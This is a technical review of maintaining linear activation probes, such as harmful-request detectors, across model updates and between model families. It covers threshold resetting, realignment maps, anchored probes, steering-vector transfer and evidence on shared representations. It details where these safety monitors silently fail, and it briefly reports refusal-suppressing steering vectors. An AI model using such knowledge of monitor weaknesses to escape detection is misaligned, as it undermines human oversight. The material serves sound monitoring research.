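The same rule makes it hard to interpret Duan's finding that no probe needed score calibration. Calibration normally only shifts or stretches the scores, so an AUROC-based test can't show that a probe needs it, even if the threshold is far off.

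An operator can combine the two repairs by realigning the activations and then re-setting the threshold on the realigned scores. Re-setting the threshold works on any scores, so the false-positive rate will return to its target. Shire and Kim's results also suggest that little else is wrong with the scores after a Procrustes map. Shifting and stretching the old benign scores predicted the realigned false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case. With the ridge map, the same calculation worked in only 56% of cases in the first phase and 63% in the second.

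Planted prompts barely affect realignment, which is one advantage it has over re-setting the threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, high-scoring harmful prompts made up as much as 1% of the texts used for fitting, and the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases. A harmful prompt still gives a valid pair of activations, so it doesn't distort the map the way it distorts a threshold that depends on the ten highest scores.

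### Refitting on the old labels

An operator who still has the labelled training prompts can run them through the new model and fit a new probe, provided the labels describe the prompts. Logistic regression on a few thousand activations is quick, and running the prompts through the model takes no longer than collecting pairs for realignment, so refitting is simpler for this operator. Realignment suits someone who received a trained probe without its data, or who had to delete the data for privacy.

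Refitting can also improve on the old probe. In Shire and Kim's comparisons of base and chat models, refitting raised AUROC above the frozen probe's in all eight cases, though by a median of only 0.006. A refit probe's scores are on a new scale, so the old threshold no longer applies, and the operator has to set a new one on benign prompts not used in the fitting.

### Probes that need less repair

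Some researchers have instead designed probes that refer to example texts, which any version of the model can process again. In *Probing by Analogy*, Leask and Al Moubayed write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of a model's activations on particular texts:

w = α₁h(x₁) + α₂h(x₂) + … + αₖh(xₖ)

To repair the probe after an update, the operator can run the same texts through the new model and sum the new activations, weighted by the old α. As few as ten activations can reportedly be enough to maintain the probe's performance.

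If the update is affine, so that h' = Ah + c, the new sum is

w' = Aw + (α₁ + … + αₖ)c

When the weights add up to zero, the shift c cancels and w' = Aw, so the recomputed direction has changed in the same way as every difference between two activations. The difference between class means is a special case, with weights of +1/n for each of n harmful prompts and −1/n for each of n benign ones.

Whether the scores also stay the same depends on how one uses the direction. The dot product w'·h' preserves differences between scores if A is a rotation, but not if A stretches some directions more than others. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix S of the activations removes that dependence. Under the update, S becomes ASAᵀ, and if μ is the mean activation,

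(Aw)ᵀ(ASAᵀ)⁻¹(Ah − Aμ) = wᵀS⁻¹(h − μ)

The matrix A has disappeared, so the score is the same for every invertible affine change. Estimating S takes unlabelled text but no labels.

Leask and Al Moubayed used their method to study why probes trained on a base model sometimes do poorly on its fine-tuned version. They conclude that simple transformations of parts of the activation space partly explain this in some cases. The method can't remove the part of an update that varies from prompt to prompt, the residual r in the earlier equation. With only ten texts, the residuals are unlikely to average out, so one text that the model now processes differently could turn the direction.

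Bakker and Louizos replace the activation itself with its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For each text, they join the residual-stream activations from every layer into one long vector, which for Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. They do the same for 300 to 600 anchor texts and compute the angle between the new vector u and each anchor's vector a:

angle = arccos(u · a / (‖u‖‖a‖))

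The probe is a linear classifier on these 300 to 600 angles. Its inputs have the same number and order in every model, whatever the model's width or depth, and the operator doesn't have to match layers between models. When the model changes, the operator runs the anchors through the new model once and keeps the probe's weights.

A rotation leaves every angle unchanged, even if each layer rotates differently, because the dot product of two vectors joined across layers is the sum of the dot products in each layer. Multiplying all activations by the same number also leaves the angles unchanged. Shifting all activations by the same vector can change them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart, but adding (10, 10) to both leaves them only about 5° apart. Anchored probes are therefore not exactly invariant to the shifts that follow many updates.

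In the XSTest experiment mentioned earlier, where Bakker and Louizos trained Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, the anchored probes lost less AUROC than standard ones. They also did better than anchored probes that used a single layer, so combining all the layers seems to help.

Most of their experiments moved a probe between separately trained models, which is a harder test. The table gives AUROC for probes trained and tested on the same model, and for anchored probes trained on one model and applied unchanged to another. On the three quiz datasets, the probe uses the activation just before the model replies to predict which of two answers is correct. On BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, it predicts whether a safety classifier would call the model's response unsafe. On MATH, it predicts from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer will be right.

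| Task | Standard probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose a source probe by testing each candidate on the other source models, using no labels from the target. For comparison, they moved standard probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and the probes performed at chance.

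Anchored probes sometimes failed completely. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred MATH probe scored about 0.52, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. Every TruthfulQA probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. An operator can't detect these failures without some labelled examples from the new model.

Anchored probes also need a threshold check. Bakker and Louizos found that transfer reduced performance more at a 10% false-positive rate than AUROC suggested, and they did not report how a threshold carried over from the old model performs.

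### What to do after an update

Suppose an operator runs a probe that detects harmful requests on a chat model of width 4,096, and the developer releases a fine-tuned version. The operator has 1,000 stored benign prompts, the probe's labelled training prompts and a separate labelled test set. On the old model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 and caught 50% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

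1. **Check the input.** Compare the two versions' width, vocabulary, chat template and default system text. Make sure the probe still averages over the same part of the conversation.
2. **Count false alarms.** Run the 1,000 benign prompts through the new model and count how many reach the old threshold. Suppose 48 do, where 10 did before. The false-positive rate has risen to about 4.8%.
3. **Re-set the threshold.** Move it to the tenth-highest of the new benign scores, which brings the rate back to about 1%.
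4. **Measure ranking and detection.** Score the labelled test set and check each category of harm separately. If AUROC is 0.94 and the probe catches about 45% of harmful prompts, the threshold was the main problem and the operator can stop here. If AUROC is 0.85 and the probe catches only 20%, the ranking has suffered, and no threshold will fix it.
5. **Repair the ranking.** Refit the probe on the old labelled prompts. If AUROC returns to 0.94, the representation had drifted and the refit probe can replace the old one. If the training data are gone, fit a Procrustes or ridge map on well over 4,096 unlabelled texts. If a refit probe also stays near 0.85, try other layers before collecting new data, since the information may have moved.
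6. **Set the threshold again.** Use benign prompts that played no part in fitting the new probe or map. Include safe prompts that sound alarming, and report their false-positive rate separately.
7. **Prepare for the next update.** Save the model's activations on a fixed set of unlabelled texts while it is still available, because realignment needs activations from both versions. For 10,000 texts at one layer, with two bytes per number, this takes about 82 megabytes.

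## Moving a probe to another model through a learned linear map

Realignment maps a fine-tuned model's activations back into its parent's space. The same calculation works for two models that differ in size or come from different developers, so an operator can try to move a probe from model A to an unrelated model B without labelling any data for B. The probe's weights have no meaning in B's coordinates, so its performance on B depends on how well a map can predict A's activations from B's. The probe experiments below cover models of up to 12 billion parameters.

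### Fitting the map and rewriting the probe

1. Take several thousand passages of unlabelled text and run each one through both models.
2. Record A's activations at the layer the probe uses and B's activations at a layer of similar depth. Pair the activations that come from the same place in the same passage.
3. Fit a matrix M and an offset c so that h_A ≈ M h_B + c. M has one row for each coordinate of A and one column for each coordinate of B, so the two widths can differ.
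4. Rewrite the probe's weights and offset for B.
5. Set a new threshold on benign prompts run through B.

For step 4, let w_A and b_A be the probe's weights and offset on raw activations. Substituting the map into the probe's score gives

w_A · h_A + b_A ≈ w_A · (M h_B + c) + b_A = (Mᵀw_A) · h_B + b_A + w_A · c

so the probe for B has

w_B = Mᵀw_A and b_B = b_A + w_A · c

For example, suppose A has two coordinates and B has three, and the fitted map is

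M = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 2, 1]], c = (0, 0.5)

A's first coordinate then equals B's first coordinate, and A's second coordinate is twice B's second plus B's third plus 0.5. If the old probe has weights w_A = (1, 1) and offset b_A = −1, the new weights are (1, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 1) = (1, 2, 1), and the new offset is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

As a check, the map sends the activation h_B = (1, 0.5, −1) to (1, 0.5), which the old probe scores as 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The new probe gives the same score directly from h_B, 1 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The operator can now discard M, and the new probe needs no more compute than any other linear probe on B.

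Step 5 matters more here than after a small update because a ridge map shrinks the spread of the scores (see the previous section), and shrinks it more when the map fits worse. Suppose the transferred probe's scores on benign prompts correlate at 0.7 with A's scores and have 0.7 times their spread. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts on A flags about 0.05% on B, and the probe also misses many more harmful prompts.

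### Why steering vectors need the opposite map

Researchers also move steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A steering vector has to go through a map fitted in the other direction, h_B ≈ N h_A + d. If someone adds δ to A's activation, the prediction for B changes by

N(h_A + δ) + d − (N h_A + d) = Nδ

The offset cancels, so the steering vector for B is Nδ.

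The two formulas can produce very different directions. Suppose B's activations equal A's except that the first coordinate is ten times as large, and that (1, 1) is both a probe and a steering vector for A. On B, the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give the same score, and the steering vector must become (10, 1) to have the same effect. These two vectors are 79° apart. The formulas agree only in special cases, such as when the map is a rotation.

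Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models*, moved probes into Gemma-3-12B with both formulas. Probes moved with the correct formula kept 86% to 91% of the advantage over chance that Gemma's own probe had, while those moved with the steering formula kept between −10% and 17%, which made them close to useless. The steering formula probably fails because Gemma's activations vary enormously along a few directions that have little to do with the concept, like the first coordinate in the example.

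However, the wrong formula still kept 62% to 87% for transfers into Llama and Qwen models, so an operator who made this mistake might get a probe that works tolerably and never notice the error.

### Choosing text, tokens and layers

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) maps between models of different sizes in the same family, while Sadeghi and Becker map between three families. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATCHA, a method that learns which layers correspond. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) transfers a steering direction for harmful tool calls (a model asking software to do something harmful) from small models to larger ones in the same family.

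| Study | Models | Text used to fit the map | Activations paired | Layers paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Siblings | 180,000 samples of web text | Every token | The most strongly correlated |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Different families | 12,800 Wikipedia passages | Last token | Similar relative depth |
| Sudakov and colleagues | Siblings and different families | About 1,000 instruction prompts | Last token | A learned mixture |
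| Bonás and colleagues | Siblings | Benign tool-use prompts | Last token | The best layer for a probe in each model |

Models from the same family often split text into identical tokens, so Chen and colleagues could pair each token in one model with the same token in the other. Samples of up to 512 tokens gave them as many as 92 million pairs. Models from different families split text differently, so a word that is one token in A may be three in B. Pairing the last tokens avoids the problem, because both models have processed the whole passage by then, but it yields only one pair per passage. Sadeghi and Becker got two pairs from each sentence by also running its first half on its own. An operator could instead pair tokens that end at the same character. If the probe averages over a stretch of text, it makes sense to fit the map on averages over the same stretch.

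The map also has to suit the format of the text the probe will run on. Chen and colleagues left special markers out of their training text and list chat-formatted text as untested. Chat-tuning changes activations at template markers a lot, so a map fitted on plain text may predict those activations poorly.

As with realignment, fitting the map takes more pairs than B has coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 passages, about three times the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B, and another 3,200 to choose the strength of the ridge penalty. Chen and colleagues trained maps in both directions together, with a penalty for failing to recover an activation after mapping it to the other model and back.

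Bonás and colleagues needed a much smaller map because they reduced both models' activations first. They kept the 256 directions along which each model's activations varied most, known as principal components, and used ridge regression to predict one model's activations along its directions from the other's. For two models of width 4,096, this regression has about 65,500 coefficients instead of 16.8 million. However, a probe may depend on a direction along which activations vary little, which the reduction would discard. Duan suspected that personal information is represented along such directions. Bonás and colleagues transferred only steering directions, so their results don't show how much the reduction would hurt a probe.

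The subject matter of the text used to fit the map may matter as much as the amount. Sadeghi and Becker's maps predicted 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on new Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test the probes. Since the fitting text needs no labels, an operator can include passages that resemble the prompts the probe will monitor. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps only on neutral text, so the benefit of this is unknown.

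Chen and colleagues chose layers by fixing one in the smaller model and finding the most similar layer in the larger one. They measured similarity with SVCCA, which reduces each layer's activations to the directions with the most variation, finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly between the two layers, and averages those correlations. The layer halfway through Pythia-70M was most similar to one a third of the way through Pythia-160M, so matching layers by relative depth isn't always best.

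Sadeghi and Becker used a layer about 44% of the way through each model. This was probably safe for their concepts, since probes trained separately at each depth performed about equally well from roughly three-eighths of the way through onward. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer at which a probe best predicted harmful tool calls, which is possible only with labelled examples from the new model.

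### Results between siblings

Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, two models trained on the same data, and tested them on eight two-class datasets. An ordinary linear probe trained on the smaller model was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model itself. They report these accuracies only in a plot, so the size of any gap is hard to state exactly. Because accuracy depends on the threshold, this test is in one respect stricter than the AUROC comparisons that follow.

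Their other probes used only 1 to 50 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the smaller model. They used the linear maps to transfer the autoencoder's dictionary to the larger model, then applied the original classifier to the same features there. This clearly beat a classifier on random features on most datasets, but it did badly on those about code and languages. When they retrained the classifier on the transferred features, it nearly matched a probe built on the larger model's own dictionary, so the maps had preserved the information even where the original weights no longer worked well. Results for GPT-2 small and medium were similar.

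The training text may explain the failures. General web text is mostly English prose, so it provides few examples of code or less common languages for fitting the map. A steering experiment on Gemma-2 by the same researchers is consistent with this explanation. They took vectors that make the 2-billion-parameter model reply in a given language and transferred them to the 9-billion-parameter model. The transferred German vector produced German replies 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the larger model's own vector. The transferred Greek vector worked 4% of the time, compared with 87% for the larger model's own. Vectors for languages more frequent in web text tended to transfer better. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether adding code or Greek to the training text would fix the problem.

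Chen and colleagues also used GPT-2 to study which features carry over. Another language model rewrote sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure. For example, a sentence about buying apples, bananas and pears might become one about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic otherwise. They then compared each feature's contribution to next-token predictions in the two models.

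Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Most safety probes are for semantic concepts, so one probe transferring well is weak evidence that another will. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that sorting features into these two groups is noisy, because it relies on another model's rewriting.

Their results also suggest that the larger model uses some of its extra coordinates for more specific meanings. A probe carried up from a small model can't detect a distinction that the small model never represented. The map also loses information. When Pythia-70M completed its predictions from mapped Pythia-160M activations, its next-token loss rose from 3.60 to 4.21 (17%). In the same test, the loss rose 9% for GPT-2 and 8% for Gemma-2.

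Bonás and colleagues worked with much larger models from the same family. Their largest jump in size was from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70-billion-parameter version. They report that the transferred directions changed how often the larger models proposed harmful tool calls, which is encouraging evidence that linear maps work at that size. But this result is about steering, so there is no refit probe to compare with.

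### Results between different families

Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, which come from three developers. They trained probes for two concepts, whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true and whether a Yelp review is positive. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Their probe is a refined version of the difference between class means. If Δ is that difference and Σ is the covariance of activations within the classes, the direction is proportional to

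(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

The inverse reduces the weight on directions where examples of the same class vary a lot. A larger λ weakens this correction and moves the direction closer to Δ.

Each share in the table is the carried probe's advantage over chance divided by that of the new model's own probe. The carried AUROCs were calculated by applying the ridge map's share to the score of the new model's own probe.

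| Concept | Moved from and to | New model's own probe, AUROC | Carried probe, AUROC | Share kept, ridge map | Share kept, Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama to Qwen | 0.96 | 0.87 | 81% | 80% |
| Truthfulness | Llama to Gemma | 0.97 | 0.92 | 89% | 89% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen to Llama | 0.96 | 0.88 | 83% | 83% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen to Gemma | 0.97 | 0.91 | 88% | 90% |
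| Truthfulness | Gemma to Llama | 0.96 | 0.92 | 91% | 93% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma to Qwen | 0.96 | 0.91 | 89% | 90% |
| Sentiment | Llama to Qwen | 0.97 | 0.91 | 89% | 95% |
| Sentiment | Llama to Gemma | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 86% | 57% |
| Sentiment | Qwen to Llama | 0.98 | 0.94 | 91% | 95% |
| Sentiment | Qwen to Gemma | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 91% | 76% |
| Sentiment | Gemma to Llama | 0.98 | 0.94 | 91% | 93% |
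| Sentiment | Gemma to Qwen | 0.97 | 0.92 | 91% | 93% |

Every transferred probe ranked examples far better than chance, even though the maps predicted less than half of the variation in activations on these texts. This is probably because, as Lee and Kondor point out, only the part of the activation that affects the probe's score has to match.

The Procrustes map, which can only rotate and reflect, did about as well as the ridge map in ten of the twelve cases, but much worse in the two that moved a sentiment probe into Gemma. This may be because it can't stretch or shrink individual directions, though it worked for truthfulness in Gemma. An operator with no labels for the new model can't predict such a failure from these results, so the ridge map looks safer for ranking.

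The percentages overstate how well the carried probes would work in use, because AUROC compresses differences near 1.0. The carried probes kept only 65% to 79% of the separation between classes (d'). If a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, it catches about 63% of positive examples at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe with 72% of that separation catches about 34%, even after the operator re-sets the threshold. Sadeghi and Becker judged the carried probes by how well they ranked examples and didn't test them at a fixed threshold.

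Their setup also gave the carried probes an advantage by using the new model's labelled data to choose λ, which an operator without labels couldn't do. The advantage was probably small, since the best λ, measured relative to each model's average variance, was similar in all three models.

The kind of probe can make a larger difference. In Gemma, the plain difference between class means separated true from false answers with an AUROC of only 0.60, and positive from negative reviews with 0.63. These directions scored between 0.52 and 0.58 after Sadeghi and Becker moved them to the other two models. The corrected probes from the same Gemma activations were among the best in the table. A probe that works poorly on its own model will usually work poorly after the move, and the difference of means is a risky choice for models like Gemma.

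Another test used a concept that depends on the model, namely whether it could answer a factual question correctly in at least one of six attempts. The models' own probes scored 0.92 to 0.94, and the transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of that advantage over chance, even though the models agreed only moderately about which questions they couldn't answer. The models declined to answer most of the questions they failed, so the probes may largely have detected that a model was about to decline.

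Sadeghi and Becker also transferred steering vectors between models, using the correct formula. The transferred vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own vector, usually less than the probes kept. It is unclear whether steering vectors are harder to transfer or the maps are at fault, because the comparison is between two different kinds of measurement. The twelve cases also come from only three models, with Gemma in eight of them, so one unusual model could affect several cases.

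The anchored probes in the previous section also transfer between model families, and they lost more performance on TruthfulQA. But the two tasks are too different to show which method is better. Bakker and Louizos's probe predicted the right answer before the reply, while Sadeghi and Becker's judged an answer already in the text.

Oozeer and colleagues tested such maps without probes in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), mapping between a single pair of layers. According to Sudakov and colleagues, Oozeer's team judged the map by substituting mapped activations into the receiving model and measuring how much its next-token predictions changed. A map that barely changes these predictions preserves what the model uses to predict text, but it may still lose a minor direction that a particular probe depends on.

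### Mapping from several layers at once

A one-to-one pairing assumes that each layer of A has a single counterpart in B. Sudakov and colleagues dropped this assumption in MATCHA. To predict one layer of A, the method takes a weighted average of the activations from all of B's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt and add up to 1. A single matrix, shared by all layers, then converts the average to A's width, and a small neural network refines the result.

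The map and the probe don't reduce to a single vector w_B because the weights vary with the prompt and the last step is nonlinear. The operator therefore has to keep the map and run it on every prompt, which takes about 0.06 milliseconds.

Sudakov and colleagues tested all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families. Twelve of the pairs were within a family. They first mapped one model's activation for a held-out prompt into the other model's space and checked whether the nearest of that model's real activations came from the same prompt. For models with the same number of layers, MATCHA succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 73% when they paired layers by relative depth. The gains were largest between families.

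MATCHA's weights roughly followed relative depth, but each layer of A used a band of neighbouring layers in B. The matches were worse when MATCHA used only the single best layer or the same weights for every prompt.

Sudakov and colleagues tested hallucination detection by applying a linear probe on A to mapped activations from B. The probe predicted whether a model's answer to a TriviaQA question was correct. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the methods they compared.

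| Map | Models of equal depth | Probe moved to a deeper model | Probe moved to a shallower model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relative depth, separate regression for each pair of layers | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Fixed mixture of layers, weighted by CKA | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
| Same relative depth, one shared map | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Learned mixture of layers (MATCHA) | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

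This comparison doesn't include a probe trained directly on B. A score of 0.69 could therefore mean that the transfer greatly reduced performance, or that hallucination on TriviaQA is hard to detect. The averages also combine sibling models with unrelated ones, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from transferring between families.

Learning the layer mixture helped less than the matching test suggests. It raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 over relative depth in two groups. For probes moved to a deeper model, the gain was 0.004, smaller than the variation between training runs. The feature conversion method mattered more. The first and third rows of the table pair the layers identically, yet the shared map beat the separate regressions by 0.05 to 0.06.

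The amount of text may explain that gap. Every model in the study has more coordinates than the roughly 1,000 training prompts, so a separate regression for each pair of layers has too little data, while the shared map learns from all layers at once. Sadeghi and Becker had more than ten times as many passages, and their single-layer linear maps worked well, though on different tasks. An operator with plenty of unlabelled text may therefore gain little from a more complex map.

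A better match between activations does not guarantee a better tool. Sudakov and colleagues also tried a plain neural network that takes all of B's layers as one long input, and it did much worse than MATCHA at matching prompts. But when they used the maps to move steering vectors that suppress refusal, with the steering strength tuned on A, the plain network gave the best result in more model pairs than MATCHA did on all three sets of harmful requests (14 to 10, 19 to 11 and 15 to 9). An operator should test a transferred probe on labelled examples from the new model before relying on it, even if the map reconstructs activations well.

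## Whether separately trained models represent concepts in the same way

A linear map can transfer a probe between unrelated models only if their activations correspond in some way. Researchers often explain such transfers by supposing that different models arrange concepts alike, up to a simple transformation. In the strong version of this hypothesis, a single rotation, or a single matrix plus an offset, maps every concept from model A to model B. Reusing one probe requires much less, because only the parts of the activations that affect its score have to match. A successful transfer therefore doesn't establish the strong version, and an operator can't conclude from it that the next probe will transfer too.

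### Where the idea comes from

Researchers fitted simple maps between separately learned representations long before today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues fitted linear maps between English and Spanish word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching for image networks in 2015. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection. If the combined network still works, the later layers can use the early layers' output. According to *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched models in 2021 with little loss of performance.

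Also in 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues aligned the later layers of image networks that had started from different random weights. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a rotation did as well as a general linear map, so the networks apparently differed mostly in their coordinates. Moschella and colleagues (2023) avoided fitted maps by using relative representations, which rely on anchor examples, as Bakker and Louizos later did for probes. With these representations, networks with different random starts or architectures could exchange components without further training.

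Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that representations converge as models become more capable, even between models with different architectures, training data or types of input. One reason they gave is that few representations suit many tasks at once. They also found that more capable language models tended to have representations of captions that more closely resembled vision models' representations of the matching images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates three claims in this proposal: that models share structure, that the shared part is growing, and that it describes the world accurately. Transferring a probe between two existing models requires only that they share structure.

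The evidence for convergence depends on the similarity measure. Huh and colleagues mainly counted how many of an item's nearest neighbours were the same in two models. With CKA, they found only a very weak trend, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. A model's depth and width can also distort such measures. If two models of width d produce random, unrelated activations for n texts, their expected CKA is about d/(d + n). With 1,000 texts, this is 0.51 at a width of 1,024 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096, so the wider pair looks more alike even though both pairs are unrelated.

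Critics have raised this kind of objection against the Platonic hypothesis itself. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Gröger and colleagues (2026) argued that some of the reported alignment may reflect a growing number of chance correlations. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend toward alignment between language and vision models continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But the language and vision models remained much less alike than two models that process the same kind of input.

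### Shared structure in language models

Lee and colleagues looked for shared structure in token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary. They compared models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 20,000 tokens, then correlated one model's similarities with another's. The similarities correlated strongly for most pairs of GPT-2 or Llama 3 models but not for the Gemma 2 models, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Some larger Llama 3 models use separate vectors for input tokens and for predicting tokens, and in those models only the similarities between prediction vectors correlated strongly.

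They also fitted a linear map between two models' prediction vectors for 100,000 tokens and used it to move steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), from one model to the other. Vectors from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly changed the 8-billion-parameter model's answers much as its own vectors did.

Since this map was fitted on the vocabulary alone, it can't have learned the behaviours from its fitting data. But the researchers compared the moved vectors only with the larger model's own vectors, not with vectors moved through a random or shuffled map. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) notes that the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained partly by distillation from larger Llama models, so the result may tell us more about related models than about separately trained ones.

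Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that an affine map can connect the activations of models with the same vocabulary and training data. They fitted such maps between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, using ten million tokens of general text for the base versions and adding real conversations for the chat versions. They computed a refusal direction in one model from 128 harmful requests and 128 ordinary instructions, mapped it to the other model, and steered that model with it. GPT-4.1 judged whether the replies were harmless. The mapped vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own, both from the smaller model to the larger and from the larger to the smaller.

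This is encouraging for models from one family, though each point on the steering curves averages only 15 replies. The researchers also added the map's offset to the steering vector, although it cancels in the correct formula, so every moved vector included a part that was the same for all concepts. Steering with a moved vector for an unrelated concept would show how much that part contributed.

Their other evidence is weaker than it appears. They took the decoders of sparse autoencoders trained on the two models, each with 16,384 features, and used least squares to predict the smaller model's decoder from the larger one's. They call the remaining error of about 114 strong evidence of a linear relationship, but unrelated decoders could give nearly the same error. If every feature's direction has length 1, as is common in sparse autoencoders, the smaller model's decoder has a norm of √16,384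 = 128. The larger model's decoder has 3,584 columns, and that many unrelated columns would account for 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared norm by chance. The error would then be 128 × √0.78, or about 113.

Two unrelated dictionaries could therefore produce the same result. Bello and colleagues report much larger errors for random matrices, but that comparison is informative only if the random entries had the same scale as the real ones. The test also requires both dictionaries to list their features in the same order, and there is no reason to expect that when they are trained separately.

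Separately trained models that share neither a language nor a vocabulary provide a harder test. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted maps between monolingual models for 36 language pairs, comparing a rotation with an affine map and a small neural network. The rotation was consistently best at finding the matching text in the other language, but it had higher reconstruction error. The matching result supports the strong version of the hypothesis, because a rotation can't stretch one space to fit the other.

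### Features across architectures

Transformers might represent concepts similarly because they share a design, so some researchers have compared them with Mamba, a state space model that summarises earlier text in a running state instead of using attention. *Towards Universality* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer and a Mamba model and measured how strongly their features' activity correlated. Most features had a similar counterpart. Both models also used similar circuits for induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The researchers warn that their autoencoders capture only a subset of the true features, and the rare features they miss may differ between models.

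*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) recorded where in a 10-million-token corpus each feature was active in a transformer and in Mamba-130m, and found that the two models grouped concepts differently. But the autoencoders used to extract the features expanded the two models' activations by different factors. A larger dictionary can split one concept into several features, so some of the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

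When features match across two models, both models respond to the same pattern in text. A linear map between the models also requires the directions of those features to be arranged similarly, which correlations in feature activity don't test. Architecture seems to affect this arrangement. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), CKA similarity between middle layers depended more on whether models read text in one direction or both than on their developer or where their training data came from. Results from a nearest-neighbour measure were inconclusive.

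### What else could explain a successful transfer

A map between two models' activations may match the main variation but lose the concept an operator cares about. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that the representations of open-weight models are strongly similar in their broad layout but less similar in their local neighbourhoods. For instance, two models might both separate chemistry from cookery but differ in which chemistry questions they place close together, and a probe for dangerous chemistry has to distinguish between chemistry questions.

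Ridge regression can make this worse because it favours the directions along which B's activations vary most. It multiplies each principal component's contribution by S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared values along that component in the fitting text and λ is the penalty. With λ = 100, a component with S = 1,000 keeps 91% of its contribution, while one with S = 10 keeps 9%.

The text used for fitting may also barely mention the concept. If one passage in 10,000 concerned weapons, the 12,800 Wikipedia passages that Sadeghi and Becker used would include about one. An operator can look for such losses without labels by scoring the same texts with the original probe on model A and the transferred probe on model B, then correlating the scores. Some of the texts need to involve the concept, or the correlation will reflect irrelevant variation.

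Another possibility is that both models represent the same surface cue, such as alarming words. Lee and Kondor tested a classifier that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking. Their jailbreak probe scored only 0.669 after transfer to Mistral, so that transfer provides no evidence of anything beyond wording. On sentiment, the transferred probe scored 0.97 and the word classifier 0.83. Sentiment depends on how words combine, so the shared information there probably goes beyond vocabulary.

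The cue can also be the model's next word. Bakker and Louizos's quiz probes read the model's activations just before it answers with a letter. The probes trained to predict that letter transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. A probe that detected only the model's chosen letter would also predict the correct answer whenever the model was right. On two-choice questions with balanced labels, its AUROC would roughly equal the model's accuracy.

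| Two-choice dataset | Average accuracy of the models | AUROC of the transferred correct-answer probe | AUROC of a probe trained on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

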